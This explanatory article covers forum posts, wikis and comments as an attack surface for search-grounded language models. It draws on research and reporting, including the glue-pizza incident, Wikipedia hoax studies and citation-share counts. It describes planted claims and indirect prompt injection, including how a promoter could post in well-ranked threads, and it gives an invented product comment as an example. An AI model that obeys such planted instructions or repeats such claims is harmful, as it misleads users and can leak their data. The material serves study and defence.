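# Social and user-generated web content as an attack surface for language model grounding

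## What does it mean for a language model to ground its answers on user-written pages?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from the large body of writing it was trained on. A chatbot that relies only on its training has no information about later events and cannot reliably show where an answer came from. Grounding means basing the model's answer on documents supplied at the time of the question. The system finds the documents and gives the model their text with the question, and the model writes its answer from them, usually with links. In its developer documentation, Google says grounding is meant to reduce made-up statements, give access to recent events and provide citations that users can check.

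Many documents from the open web are forum threads, social media posts, wiki articles and comments. Anyone can write these, and usually nobody checks them before they appear. AI search tools, research agents and browser assistants read such pages, so a stranger's comment can become part of what the model reads before it answers.

### From question to cited answer

A plain chatbot answers a question straight away, but the model in a grounded system first assesses whether a search would help. If so, it writes its own search queries, often several at once. Google calls this query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, the user asks "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", and the model's queries include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

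The search engine returns a ranked list of results for each query, each with a search snippet, an extract of about 25 words. Some systems give the model only the snippets, while others also fetch the page. OpenAI's web search tool lets a model run a search, open a page or look for something within a page, and developers can restrict the tool to stored copies instead of the live web. Anthropic offers a tool that retrieves a page's full text when the model calls for it.

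A sentence planted in a forum thread makes up far more of what the model reads if the model gets a snippet containing it instead of the full page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open-source research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. By default, all three saw Reddit threads only as snippets, because Reddit blocks simple automated requests for its pages. The full threads in their tests had a median length of about 1,000 words, while a snippet is a sentence or two.

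Pages are often too long to use whole, so many systems cut them into chunks. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built a plain version of the pipeline for testing attacks. It cuts pages into passages of 256, 512 or 768 units (presumably tokens, the word fragments in which models process text), each overlapping the next by 128. OmniThink uses pieces of roughly 1,000 characters. When a forum thread is cut up this way, one chunk may hold the end of one person's reply and the start of another's, without the post that both were answering.

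Next the system ranks the chunks. Sparse retrieval scores a chunk by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Dense retrieval converts the query and the chunk into embeddings, long lists of numbers that approximate meaning, and compares them. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the embedding of the query and p is the embedding of the passage, and the value approaches 1 as the directions of the two lists get closer. Both methods estimate whether a passage is about the question, but they don't test whether the passage is true.

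Guo and Wei's pipeline keeps only the top five chunks by default, and OmniThink keeps the top three for each section of the report. STORM and Co-STORM use a cruder method, joining the retrieved text and cutting it off at a word limit, so a passage's position on the page can determine whether it is kept. The limit is 4,000 words for STORM and 1,000 words for each turn of Co-STORM's internal conversation.

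The system then combines the operator's instructions, the user's question and the surviving passages into one text input for the model. Developers can add labels and warnings, but these are part of the same text. Guo and Wei's template, for example, includes a warning to ignore any instructions in the retrieved passages and a request to cite the passage that supports each claim.

Finally, the model writes the answer and the system attaches citations. In Google's worked example, the question is who won Euro 2024, the football championship, and the reply links one passage to Al Jazeera and another to UEFA, the tournament's organiser. A link shows the user where a statement came from, but it is not evidence that anyone checked the statement. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more sources than it cites, so a page can shape an answer without being cited.

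### Who picks the pages

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection, puts the best passages into the model's input and has the model answer from them. In older systems the collection is fixed, such as a company's manuals. According to Zhang and colleagues, the operator of such a system usually knows the sources in advance, few people can write to them, and one question normally triggers one search. Outsiders therefore have trouble getting text in, but this protection depends on what the operator loads. Guo and Wei observe that developers now index public web pages and social media for RAG, and such a collection is full of strangers' text from the start.

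Live web search replaces the fixed collection with a search engine's index, so anyone who can write on an indexed page may contribute to an answer. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places in its search results, work this way.

A deep-research agent splits a question into many web searches and writes a cited report from what it finds. OpenAI's *Deep research* describes models that can draw on hundreds of sources and take tens of minutes per task. In ChatGPT, an intermediate model asks the user clarifying questions and rewrites the request in more detail before the research starts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, STORM retrieved 28.4 different pages per question on average, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 5.9. User-written pages supplied between 17 and 23 percent of everything the three retrieved. The exact searches vary from run to run, so nobody can list them beforehand.

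With a browser assistant, the user picks the page by opening it. The assistant can summarise the page without any search or ranking, and it may read the comments along with the article. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined an early example, the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and found that text on the open page could affect the model even when the user could not see it. Researchers later demonstrated a similar weakness in the Comet browser using a Reddit comment. What current browser agents read may differ from what the user sees because, according to Google, they may work from screenshots, the page's underlying code structure or its accessibility tree, a description of the page that screen readers also use.

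### What counts as user-generated content

User-generated content (UGC) is web text that members of the public post on a site they do not own. In a curated source, an editor, reviewer or responsible institution approves the text before publication. Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors also remove false statements, but mostly after the text is published, and by then a search engine may have stored it.

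Wikis are therefore UGC. This includes Wikipedia, which many readers trust more than most forums, since members of the public can in most cases edit it without an editor's prior approval. Zhang and colleagues count it among their eight UGC platforms, with Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. (Their agents read only the text on a YouTube page, such as the title and description, not the video.) A personal site falls between the two categories. It is not UGC in the strict sense because its author owns it, but no reviewer checks its content before publication.

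Comments under a news article are user-generated content on an otherwise curated page. They can share the article's web address, and a system that sorts sources by domain will treat both alike. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list of domains can miss publicly writable pages elsewhere, but such lists are the simplest tool available. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample search about semaglutide, a diabetes drug, which allows sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. An approved list is fairly easy to write for a drug, but it is hard to know which sites to include for a question about the best brunch in a given town.

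### Planted claims and planted instructions

Two different attacks use these pages. A planted claim is a false or promotional statement that someone places on a page so that a model will repeat it. Here is an invented one, as it might appear in a thread about lawns:

> Three summers of clover and nothing worked.
> Pellworth Lawn Salt cleared it in a week, and it's safe for dogs.

Pellworth Lawn Salt is fictitious. If a system retrieves the comment, the model may recommend the product and link to the thread as evidence. The software has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because its task was to report what web pages say about weeds. The model may also have no other information about the product to compare with the comment.

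A planted instruction, or indirect prompt injection, is a command that someone places in a page so that a model reading the page will carry it out. The command need not relate to the page's subject. OpenAI warns that a model that obeys one may, for example, send private data to an outside destination. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile command, whereas here it arrives inside a document and the user is the victim.

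Greshake and colleagues gave the first full account of this second attack. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so someone with no access to a user's system can steer it by writing on a page that the model will later read. They listed websites, social media posts, emails and code repositories among the places to plant such text, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running an untrusted program. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves, and catalogued harms ranging from data theft and fraud to false summaries. These worked examples show that the attack is possible, but they do not measure how often it succeeds.

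People tend to confuse the two attacks when the result is a false summary, because an instruction could also make a model recommend Pellworth Lawn Salt, and the user would see much the same answer. But the attacks need different remedies. A model that ignores every command in retrieved text could still repeat the lawn comment, which contains no command, and checking facts would not stop an instruction to forward someone's email.

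Researchers also measure planted claims and planted instructions separately. For planted claims, they report a mention rate, the share of answers that name what the attacker wanted named. For planted instructions, they report an attack success rate, which Guo and Wei calculate as the share of test questions on which the model followed the instruction. Because the two rates measure different things, a higher rate for one attack does not mean it is more dangerous. Guo and Wei also use the term "retrieval poisoning" for tampering that moves an attacker's page up the ranking, which can help either kind of text reach the model.

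### Glue in the pizza sauce

Google launched AI Overviews to all its users in the United States in mid-May 2024. Within days, people searching for a way to make cheese stick to pizza were getting advice to add "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to a joke that a Reddit user named Fucksmith had posted 11 years earlier. The $60 million is the annual price of a data-sharing agreement between the two companies. Futurism's *In Deep Dish* pointed out that the top comment in the same thread was "Too much sauce, bro", which was a better answer.

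A Google spokesperson told the BBC that these were "isolated examples" (*Glue pizza and eat rocks*). Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, later gave a longer explanation in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. She wrote that AI Overviews run on Google's ordinary ranking systems and show only information that top web results support. By her account, the errors generally came from misread queries, misread nuances of language, or a shortage of good material on the subject, rather than from hallucination, in which a model makes statements up.

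Reid's example of a shortage was the question "How many rocks should I eat?", which almost nobody had asked before that month. One of the few pages to address it was a piece of satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. She blamed the glue answer on "sarcastic or troll-y content" from discussion forums, but said forums were often a great source of first-hand information.

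The explanation is consistent with how the pipeline works, because retrieval selects for relevance and the glue comment was on topic. Reid did not explain why the system used it instead of the top comment, or how much of the surrounding thread the model received. A person reading that thread would have had the username and the other replies as warnings. The comment was not an attack, since it predated the product that repeated it by about a decade. But someone who wants a false statement to appear in an answer can write a similar comment and make it sound sincere.

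Google reported more than a dozen technical changes, including one to "limit the use of user-generated content in responses that could offer misleading advice". Others restricted satire, nonsensical queries and some health questions. Google did not say how much it reduced its use of user-generated content or which sites the change affected, and its current guide for website owners still lists forum discussions among the content its AI features can show. Reid also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview, but that figure does not measure how often the answers were wrong.

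*The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024), published on 12 June 2024, describes a test that The Verge, a technology news site, ran after the first round of fixes. Asked how much glue to add to pizza, Google gave the same advice again, this time citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Fortune's own reporters then tried similar searches and got no AI Overview. A limit on user-generated content would not have excluded the source in The Verge's test, because it was a news article that repeated the joke as an example of a mistake.

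## Why are user-written pages easier to attack than curated sources?

Someone attacking a grounded model first has to get text onto a page that the model will read. On a forum or wiki, they can use the same comment box or edit button as everyone else. On a newspaper's or government's site, they would have to persuade an editor or official to publish the text, get a job there, or break in. The main difference between user-written and curated pages is how easily an attacker can get what security researchers call write access, the ability to add or change text. An attacker needs this access to plant either claims or instructions.

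Zhang and colleagues point out that studies of attacks on RAG systems generally assume the attacker can already write to the collection, which is often unrealistic when the collection is private or curated. The assumption does hold for most of Reddit, where anyone with an account can post.

### Who can publish, and who checks

Individual sites differ, but these are the usual arrangements for six kinds of page:

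| Page | Who can publish | Who checks first | Identity needed | What a lie costs its author | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comment | Anyone with an account | Usually nobody | A username | The comment, perhaps the account | Within minutes or never, depending on the moderators |
| Wiki edit | On most pages, anyone | Usually nobody | A username at most | The edit, perhaps the account | Often within two days, sometimes after years |
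| Self-owned site | Anyone who rents a domain | Nobody | Contact and payment details, often hidden from the public | The rent, and legal trouble if someone traces the owner | When the owner, the hosting company or a court acts |
| Company page | Staff and agencies | Managers, sometimes lawyers | A job or contract | Complaints, lawsuits or fines for the company | When the company corrects it |
| Newspaper article | Reporters and invited writers | An editor | A name known to the editor | A job or reputation, possibly a libel case | Usually after a complaint |
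| Government page | Officials with access | A superior or press office | An official post | Disciplinary action or dismissal | When the department corrects it |

An attacker on a forum can keep posting after moderators delete a comment. If each attempt takes an amount c of time and money, and a share s of attempts survives moderation, each surviving comment takes c/s on average. For example, if a comment takes two minutes to write and moderators delete nine out of ten, the attacker spends about 20 minutes per surviving comment. The formula no longer holds once failures make later attempts harder, as when moderators ban the accounts or filter the name of the product being promoted. Some communities also refuse posts from new accounts, although attackers can buy older ones.

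A reporter who invents a story risks their career the first time they try it. Customers can sue a company that lies about its product, and regulators can fine it. These penalties don't stop every lie, but they make it hard to keep trying until one succeeds.

Speed of removal is the only area where curated pages have no clear advantage over user-written ones. Any reader can report a comment and almost any editor can undo a wiki edit, so an obvious falsehood may disappear within minutes. An error on a government page stays until the department changes it, even if many readers have noticed it.

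Forums also vary in how they treat unreliable material. A Reddit study by Corsi and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that members moderated much more in communities with well-established rules and roles, while other communities consistently upvoted low-credibility material. Zhang and colleagues never posted their own attack text, so they did not test how long it would survive. They expect that an attacker might have to repost repeatedly in a heavily moderated community, and that text would last longer on niche forums and personal blogs.

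If a system relies on a search index, the timing of a deletion also matters. New text takes a while to appear in search results. If a moderator deletes a comment before the search engine crawls the page, the comment never enters the index. If the moderator deletes it afterward, the engine may keep showing the old extract until it crawls the page again.

### The content-injection barrier

*Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) proposed sorting the sources that AI search tools cite by how hard it would be for an attacker to publish there, a difficulty it called the content-injection barrier. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, August 2026) developed the idea further. Both papers apply it to questions about the positions of political parties in the United States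 and Japan.

The 2026 version classifies a cited page in up to three steps. It first compares the page's domain with a list of official domains belonging to the party in the question. If the domain is not on the list, two AI search models from different companies each assign the publisher to a category, such as "Media" or "Government". They work from the page's full web address and its WHOIS record, the registration data for the domain. Where the models disagree, the researchers decide by hand. A fixed rule then converts the category into a barrier class. In simplified notation, for a citation c and a party P:

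barrier(c) = primary, if the domain of c belongs to P
barrier(c) = class(category(c)), otherwise

There are five classes:

- Primary sources are the official sites of the party in the question. An attacker would need control of the party's own website to write there.
- Opponent sources are the sites of rival parties. Strangers can't write on these either, but the owner has an obvious motive to describe the party unfavourably, which is presumably why they have a class of their own.
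- Low-barrier sources are domains where users or owners can publish and edit freely. The class combines the categories "Platform" and "Owned", because neither involves editorial oversight. The 2025 paper gives Reddit, X and personal blogs as examples and notes that publishing there takes only registration.
- Medium-barrier sources belong to media organisations and other companies. They have an editorial process, but journalistic bias or commercial interests may affect what they publish.
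- High-barrier sources are academic and government domains. Mochizuki and Noguchi place them at the top because their authors have a duty to be neutral and objective, and because manipulation is difficult.

Only low, medium and high form a scale. Whether a page counts as primary or opponent depends on the question. The Democratic Party's website is a primary source for a question about Democrats and an opponent source for one about Republicans, but it is equally hard to break into either way. The reason given for the high class also mixes the author's duty to be neutral with how hard it is for outsiders to get access. A government department may have a website that is very hard for outsiders to edit and still have a stake in how people see the ruling party.

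The categories are broad. Mochizuki and Noguchi acknowledge that their method treats a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) as being as hard to publish as a peer-reviewed article, and that it ignores differences between newspapers. The method also classifies text by its publisher, not by the part of the page that a system quotes, so a reader's comment under a newspaper article would normally count as medium-barrier text.

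The low-barrier class includes both Reddit threads and self-owned sites, which are not user-generated content, so a figure for low-barrier citations does not cover user-written pages alone. The two also pose different problems for an attacker. Other people can't easily delete a page on the attacker's own site, but a new site still has to get into search results. A comment can be removed at any time, but the page it appears on may already rank well.

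### What a comment gains from its host

Mochizuki and Noguchi describe two conditions that planted text has to meet. The search engine must rank the page highly enough for the system to retrieve it, and the model must then use the text in its answer. A new website usually fails the first condition because search engines rank pages partly by signals that take time to build up, such as links from other sites. Zhang and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to get a page into the results by noting that the search engine optimisation industry takes in more than $80 billion a year.

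Posting a comment avoids most of the work of getting a new site to rank. Suppose the maker of Pellworth Lawn Salt, the fictitious product from the earlier example, wants to appear in answers about clover. A new site called "Best Lawn Salts Reviewed" would have to compete with other gardening sites. A reply in a popular thread about clover is on a page that search engines already rank, and the maker can find such a thread by searching for questions people are likely to ask. Since AI Overviews use Google's ordinary rankings, a thread that ranks well on Google also has a good chance of reaching the model.

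The comment also benefits from the site's reputation. A citation to a well-known forum looks like the experience of ordinary gardeners, while one to an unfamiliar product site looks like advertising. If a developer only allows sources from a list of approved domains and the forum is on it, the comment is allowed too.

How much an attacker gains depends on what the platform allows. Zhang and colleagues distinguish append-only platforms such as Reddit, where a stranger can add a comment but can't change anyone else's, from open-edit platforms such as Wikipedia, where a stranger can change existing text. A forum comment appears under a username, next to replies that may contradict it, whereas a sentence added to a wiki article reads as part of the article, with no author shown beside it.

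Posting a comment in a suitable thread doesn't guarantee that it will reach the model. The search snippet may come from another part of the thread, and a system that fetches the whole page may cut it off before the newest replies. Some forums also lock old threads, which often rank highest in search results.

### Wikipedia: publish first, review later

Wikipedia is as open to new text as a forum is, but its review after publication is far more organised. Volunteers and automated programs watch for bad changes, and any editor can restore the previous text because the site keeps every earlier version. A false sentence can therefore be difficult to keep on Wikipedia, even though it is easy to add.

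*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) examined changes that newcomers made to articles in their first 14 days, and its data show that review can be fast.

Wikipedia tagged 16,381 of these changes as reverted. Editors reverted about three in four of them (12,666) within 48 hours, including 1,375 that the newcomers undid themselves. The reverted edits include clumsy and accidental changes as well as false ones. The figures also cover only edits that somebody caught, so they don't measure how many false statements went unnoticed.

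The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (2008) describes a test in which P.D. Magnus deliberately inserted small fibs into biographies of famous and semi-famous philosophers. Editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours and marked some others as needing a citation. The median response time was 2 hours and 15 minutes, and about twice that for less prominent articles. This median must cover only the fibs that someone noticed, because at least half were still uncorrected after two days. In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023), Magnus repeated the test and reported "surprisingly similar results", but conceded that the original methods were crude.

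Mistakes that don't look like vandalism can last much longer. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, followed 1,181 citations of retracted scientific papers. Of these, 71.6 percent needed repair because editors had added them either before the retraction or afterwards without a warning. The problem citations lasted a median of 3.68 years. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only when someone removed it or put a warning in the article's main text, not just in the reference list.

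According to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, the median delay before repair was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days in the health sciences and 2,720 days in the life sciences. Citations that a program called RetractionBot had flagged tended to be repaired sooner, while those to papers with many academic citations tended to take longer. Nobody had planted these errors, and most of the citations needing repair were to papers that were still in good standing when an editor added them. But they show that a false statement with a respectable-looking reference can stay on Wikipedia for years if it attracts little attention.

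These results are compatible, because most false edits can disappear quickly while a few last for years. Suppose people make 100 false edits a year to a wiki, and editors remove 90 of them after two hours but miss the other ten for five years. The median lifetime is two hours. Once the wiki has been running for more than five years, the number of false statements on it at any moment is the yearly number of edits times their average lifetime in years:

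100 × (0.9 × 2 hours + 0.1 × 5 years) ≈ 50

Almost all of those 50 come from the ten edits a year that editors missed. A search engine visiting at a random moment is much more likely to collect one of these missed edits than a falsehood that lasts two hours. The median therefore understates how much the rare long-lived edits matter for grounding.

#### The Zhemao hoaxes

Some of the longest-lived falsehoods on Wikipedia took little effort to create. In May 2005 an unregistered user, active for 11 minutes, wrote two unsourced sentences about an Australian Aboriginal god named Jar'Edo Wens. The god did not exist, and the name was probably a respelling of "Jared Owens". The article stayed up for almost ten years.

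Between 2012 and 2022, an editor on Chinese Wikipedia known as Zhemao wrote over 200 connected articles about events in medieval Russia that never happened. She could not read Russian, so she ran sources through translation software and made up whatever was missing. One article described the soil and refining methods of a silver mine at Kashin, a real town that had no such mine.

She claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to make it look like other people supported her work. Her references often named obscure or nonexistent editions of books. Other editors usually checked that an article had references and wasn't copied, but not whether an obscure book supported what the article said. One of her articles, on Soviet deportations of Chinese people, became a "featured article", a label for the site's best work, and translations appeared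 on the English, Arabic and Russian Wikipedias. In early 2022, a veteran editor gave her an award.

A novelist, Yifan, discovered the hoax while researching a book, when he noticed that the Russian versions of the hoaxer's articles were much shorter or didn't exist. He asked Russian speakers to check the references and posted his findings on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, in June 2022. Editors blocked the hoaxer's accounts and deleted most of the articles that same month, but it had taken about ten years for anyone to identify the problem.

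Zhemao apologised and said she had written many of the later articles to fill gaps in her first inventions. She blamed loneliness for the extra accounts. A commercial attacker would have little reason to spend a decade on fake medieval history, but the same method would work for a smaller lie. A plausible claim with a reference that few people can check is harder to catch than an insult or an absurd claim.

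How easily a user-written page can be attacked depends largely on who reviews it. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) cites earlier research showing that editors find and deal with many hoaxes quickly, and that community governance is crucial against organised disinformation. The paper studies a fork, a separately run copy of Russian Wikipedia without the original community's governance. Shi and colleagues cite work on smaller language editions, where a few users can take control of editing and let misinformation persist. An article's presence on a wiki is therefore weak evidence that many people have checked it.

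All of this evidence concerns false statements. Editors might remove a visible command to a language model sooner than a false statement, because it would look strange in an encyclopedia article, but none of these studies measured that.

### Curated sources can fail too

False text also appears on sites that look official, and sometimes on sites that are, which is one objection to separating user-written pages from curated sources. In the Doppelganger operation, for example, operators created more than 700 fake news websites that imitated the designs of real media, according to a report cited by Mochizuki and Noguchi from EU DisinfoLab, a research group that tracks disinformation. A person or program judging those pages by their appearance could easily mistake them for journalism.

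However, no newspaper editor reviewed what the clones published. Anyone can register a domain and copy a layout, so Mochizuki and Noguchi put such sites in the low class. They use the clones to argue against judging a source by its content alone. Some proposed systems estimate a page's authority partly from the layout quality and amount of advertising in a screenshot, and a good clone might score well. A domain's registration record is harder to copy than a site's layout, although owners can often hide their names from the public record. A clone also starts without the real newspaper's search ranking, whereas a comment on an established forum can benefit from the forum's existing ranking.

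Hijacked official pages are a more serious problem for the classification. If someone breaks into a university's website and adds a paragraph, the domain and its registration record stay the same, so the page still counts as high-barrier. Zhang and colleagues note that blocking user-generated content would miss such compromised sites, but they don't estimate how common they are. Breaking in normally takes more skill than posting a comment and carries a risk of prosecution, but it may still be fairly easy on a neglected site with old software. A barrier class based on the publisher's type can't account for this.

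Editors also make mistakes, and a planted claim can reach a curated source without any break-in. McGill University's *Can You Trust Dr. Wikipedia?* describes how two students made up an inventor of the toaster after a professor warned them not to rely on Wikipedia. The hoax lasted about a decade, and major outlets including the BBC repeated it as fact. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* names the invented man as Alan MacMasters and says his article had a photograph and a handful of citations.

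Circular reporting can make a planted claim look better supported than it is. A journalist repeats an unsourced statement from Wikipedia, and an editor then cites the journalist's article as its source. A grounded system that retrieves both pages may treat them as independent sources, although both trace back to the same edit. The attacker has edited only the wiki, but the claim now also appears on a medium-barrier site.

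These cases show that someone can plant false text in a curated source, sometimes with little effort. A forum is still easier to attack. Someone promoting a lawn product can post in ten threads of their choice in one afternoon, whereas the students had no control over which newsrooms would repeat their joke, or when.

### What the barrier measures

The content-injection barrier is a rough estimate of how much time or money an attacker would need to place content on a site. It isn't measured in units such as hours or dollars, and it assumes that the attacker publishes by the normal route for that kind of site. It can still show that a system relies on pages where a stranger could write today.

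The source's class doesn't measure whether a page is true. Mochizuki and colleagues found that answers about American politics often cited the American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that publishes presidential speeches and papers with minimal editing. The archive is in the high class because its publisher is academic, and an outsider would struggle to insert a fake speech. But if a president said something false, an accurate transcript includes it.

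Pages that are easy to contribute to can also be wrong without being attacked. heise online's *Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information* describes a check of a random sample of articles that counted an error only when two human reviewers were convinced of it. More than a third of the articles had problems; at least 20 percent contained outdated information, and almost as many contained information that had never been correct. Old population figures and honest mistakes are a problem for grounding, but they are weak evidence of how hard an attack would be.

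The most tightly controlled source is not always the best one. Mochizuki and Noguchi favour official party sites for questions about a party's position, but they warn that organisations may present only their positive side. For a product, they recommend independent reviews alongside the maker's own page. Many online reviews come from customers, so a system that avoided every page that is easy to post on would miss reviews from some of the people best placed to contradict an advertisement.

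The barrier doesn't measure attack success either, as Mochizuki and Noguchi state. They planted no content and did not look for malicious pages. A comment that is easy to post may never appear in a search result, or the model may read it and leave it out of the answer. In the 2025 study, Mochizuki and colleagues compared each cited page with the answer by finding the pair of sentences closest in meaning. Low-barrier pages tended to produce weaker matches than medium- and high-barrier ones, which suggests that they often contributed less to the wording of the answer. But a weak match doesn't prove that a page had no effect, because a model could take a product's name from a comment and use it in an otherwise different sentence.

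## How much do AI search systems rely on user-written pages?

The reported share of user-written pages ranges from less than 1 percent to more than half. The counts cover different systems, questions and months, and they measure different things. A retrieved share covers every page that a system's searches return, while a cited share covers only the pages that the finished answers link to. Some firms instead report an answer share, the percentage of answers with at least one link to a given site. For example, if a system writes ten answers with five links each, and half of the answers contain one link to Reddit, then Reddit has 10 percent of the citations but appears in 50 percent of the answers.

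The share of retrieved pages that are user-written matters most to an attacker, since a planted comment can influence an answer that doesn't link to it. Outsiders can reliably measure this share only in open-source systems, because commercial products generally show the pages they cite but not every page they retrieve.

### Consumer questions

Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions to STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and to two commercial products, Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research. The questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast contract, finding brunch and choosing antivirus software.

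| System | User-generated share of retrieved pages | User-generated share of citations | Reddit's part of the user-generated citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% | 72.9% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% | 65.8% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% | 46.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not visible | 12.1% | 58.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Not visible | 0.4% | Too few to break down |

Reddit also supplied between 53.7 and 70.7 percent of the user-generated pages that the open systems retrieved. Multiplying this by the user-generated share of all retrieved pages gives Reddit about 12 percent of the pages each of the three systems retrieved. OmniThink has a higher user-generated total mainly because it found many more YouTube pages.

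These percentages would probably be lower for a random sample of questions. Zhang and colleagues chose topics where community advice was likely to turn up and manipulation could do harm, and they state that the set doesn't represent web searches in general. Their figures are more useful as an estimate for the questions a dishonest advertiser would care about.

OpenAI Deep Research cited only three user-generated pages among 748 citations. It also cited fewer pages overall, about four per report compared with Gemini's 29. Its searches may have returned few forum threads, or it may have read threads but cited other pages. The citations are consistent with both explanations, so three is only the minimum number of user-generated pages it retrieved.

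### Political questions

OpenAI's model also stood out on political questions. In May 2026, Mochizuki and Noguchi asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, all with web search on, about the positions of 13 parties in the United States and Japan, and collected 3,861 answers. Low-barrier sources, the sites where users or owners can publish freely, made up at most 0.1 percent of GPT-5's citations in either country, but 12.9 percent of Gemini's in the United States and 17.2 percent in Japan. GPT-5 mostly cited the official site of the party in the question, while Claude's American answers relied most on media and company pages.

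GPT-5's low figure may not be stable. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier study by their group found low-barrier shares of 7 to 30 percent across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and an older Gemini model.

Mochizuki and Noguchi found that the models cited nearly the same mix of sources whether the user was described as a well-informed conservative, a well-informed progressive or someone with no political knowledge. The mix depended much more on which party the question was about. In the United States, official party sites supplied 86.8 percent of GPT-5's citations for opposition parties, but only 10.3 percent for the ruling Republicans. Mochizuki and Noguchi suggest that ruling parties attract more coverage, which can crowd out their own pages. The Green Party does not fit this explanation, since its name returned more Google results than either major party's and GPT-5 still cited its official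 pages often.

### Search results or the model's choice?

A system may cite few forum threads because its searches don't find them or because the model doesn't cite the ones they find. Mochizuki and Noguchi argue that the search step is largely responsible. The companies don't disclose which search engines they use, so the researchers compared each model's citations with the top ten results from Brave Search. When a model cited few official party pages, the Brave results also tended to contain fewer of them and more low-barrier pages. The models may be writing queries that fail to find the official sites.

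Brave's search results matched the citations of Claude and Gemini more closely than those of GPT-5. For American questions, the correlation between the official share of search results and of citations was about 0.7 for Claude, just under 0.6 for Gemini, and 0.31 to 0.55 for GPT-5, depending on the user description. GPT-5's official share also differed from Brave's by 30 to 40 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 or 13 for the other two. GPT-5 may use a very different search engine, write queries aimed at official sites, or choose more strictly among the results. A direct test would give every model the same search results and compare their citations.

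The three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, provide better evidence that searching matters, because Zhang and colleagues logged both what each system retrieved and what it cited. All three used the same search service and language model, but the user-generated share of what they retrieved ranged from 16.7 to 23.4 percent because they planned their research differently. The share was nearly the same among the sources that STORM and Co-STORM cited, and 4.5 percentage points lower among those that OmniThink cited.

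Some commercial systems use the "site:" operator, which restricts a search to one website, to search only Reddit. According to Peec AI's *Reddit in AI search*, Grok does this in 10.5 percent of its chats. In such a search, a planted comment has to outrank only other Reddit pages.

### Industry counts and the fall of 2026

The largest counts come from firms that sell data, software or advice to companies that want to appear in AI answers. These firms have an interest in showing that the choice of website matters, and their questions may be disproportionately about products and brands.

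Citation studies from early 2026 generally ranked Reddit at or near the top of the sites that AI search systems cite. Peec AI examined 30 million cited sources in the United States and ranked Reddit first, followed by YouTube, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, Forbes, G2, Yelp, Facebook, Medium and TechRadar. Members of the public write or upload much of the content on all of these sites except Forbes and TechRadar, which are mainly publishers. Peec AI also found that on Google's AI products in non-English markets, 40 to 73 percent of Reddit citations led to Reddit's own machine translations, so an English comment can support an answer in another language.

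Semrush, which sells search marketing software, also found Reddit to be the most cited domain across ChatGPT Search, Google AI Mode and Perplexity in an analysis of 325,000 prompts, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit Is the Top Cited Domain Across ChatGPT Search, Google AI Mode* (2026). Semrush figures used by Voronoi, a data graphics site, give Reddit 11.3 percent of citations and LinkedIn 11.0 percent. Semrush worked with LinkedIn on the analysis and included professional topics relevant to LinkedIn, which may have helped it reach second place.

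Several firms have counted ChatGPT's citations separately. MediaPost reported Profound's analysis of more than a billion citations, and Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* covers a later period in the United States. Two other counts found that citations of Reddit fell sharply in 2026. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports Promptwatch's count, and Infobae's *Un análisis revela que ChatGPT cita cada vez menos a Reddit* (2026) reports Ahrefs' count, which is based on 2.4 to 3.8 million American answers a month.

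| Count | Period | Measure | Reddit | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profound, via MediaPost | Summer 2025 | Share of citations | Over 10% | Nearly 13% |
| Similarweb | January–February 2026 | Share of citations | 11.97% | 13.15% |
| Promptwatch, via Axios | 18 July–7 August 2026 | Share of citations | 3.83% | Not given |
| Promptwatch, via Axios | 14–17 August 2026 | Share of citations | 0.52% | Not given |
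| Ahrefs, via Infobae | March 2026 | Share of answers | About 1 in 5 | 1 in 7 |
| Ahrefs, via Infobae | Late September 2026 | Share of answers | 1 in 43 | 1 in 35 |

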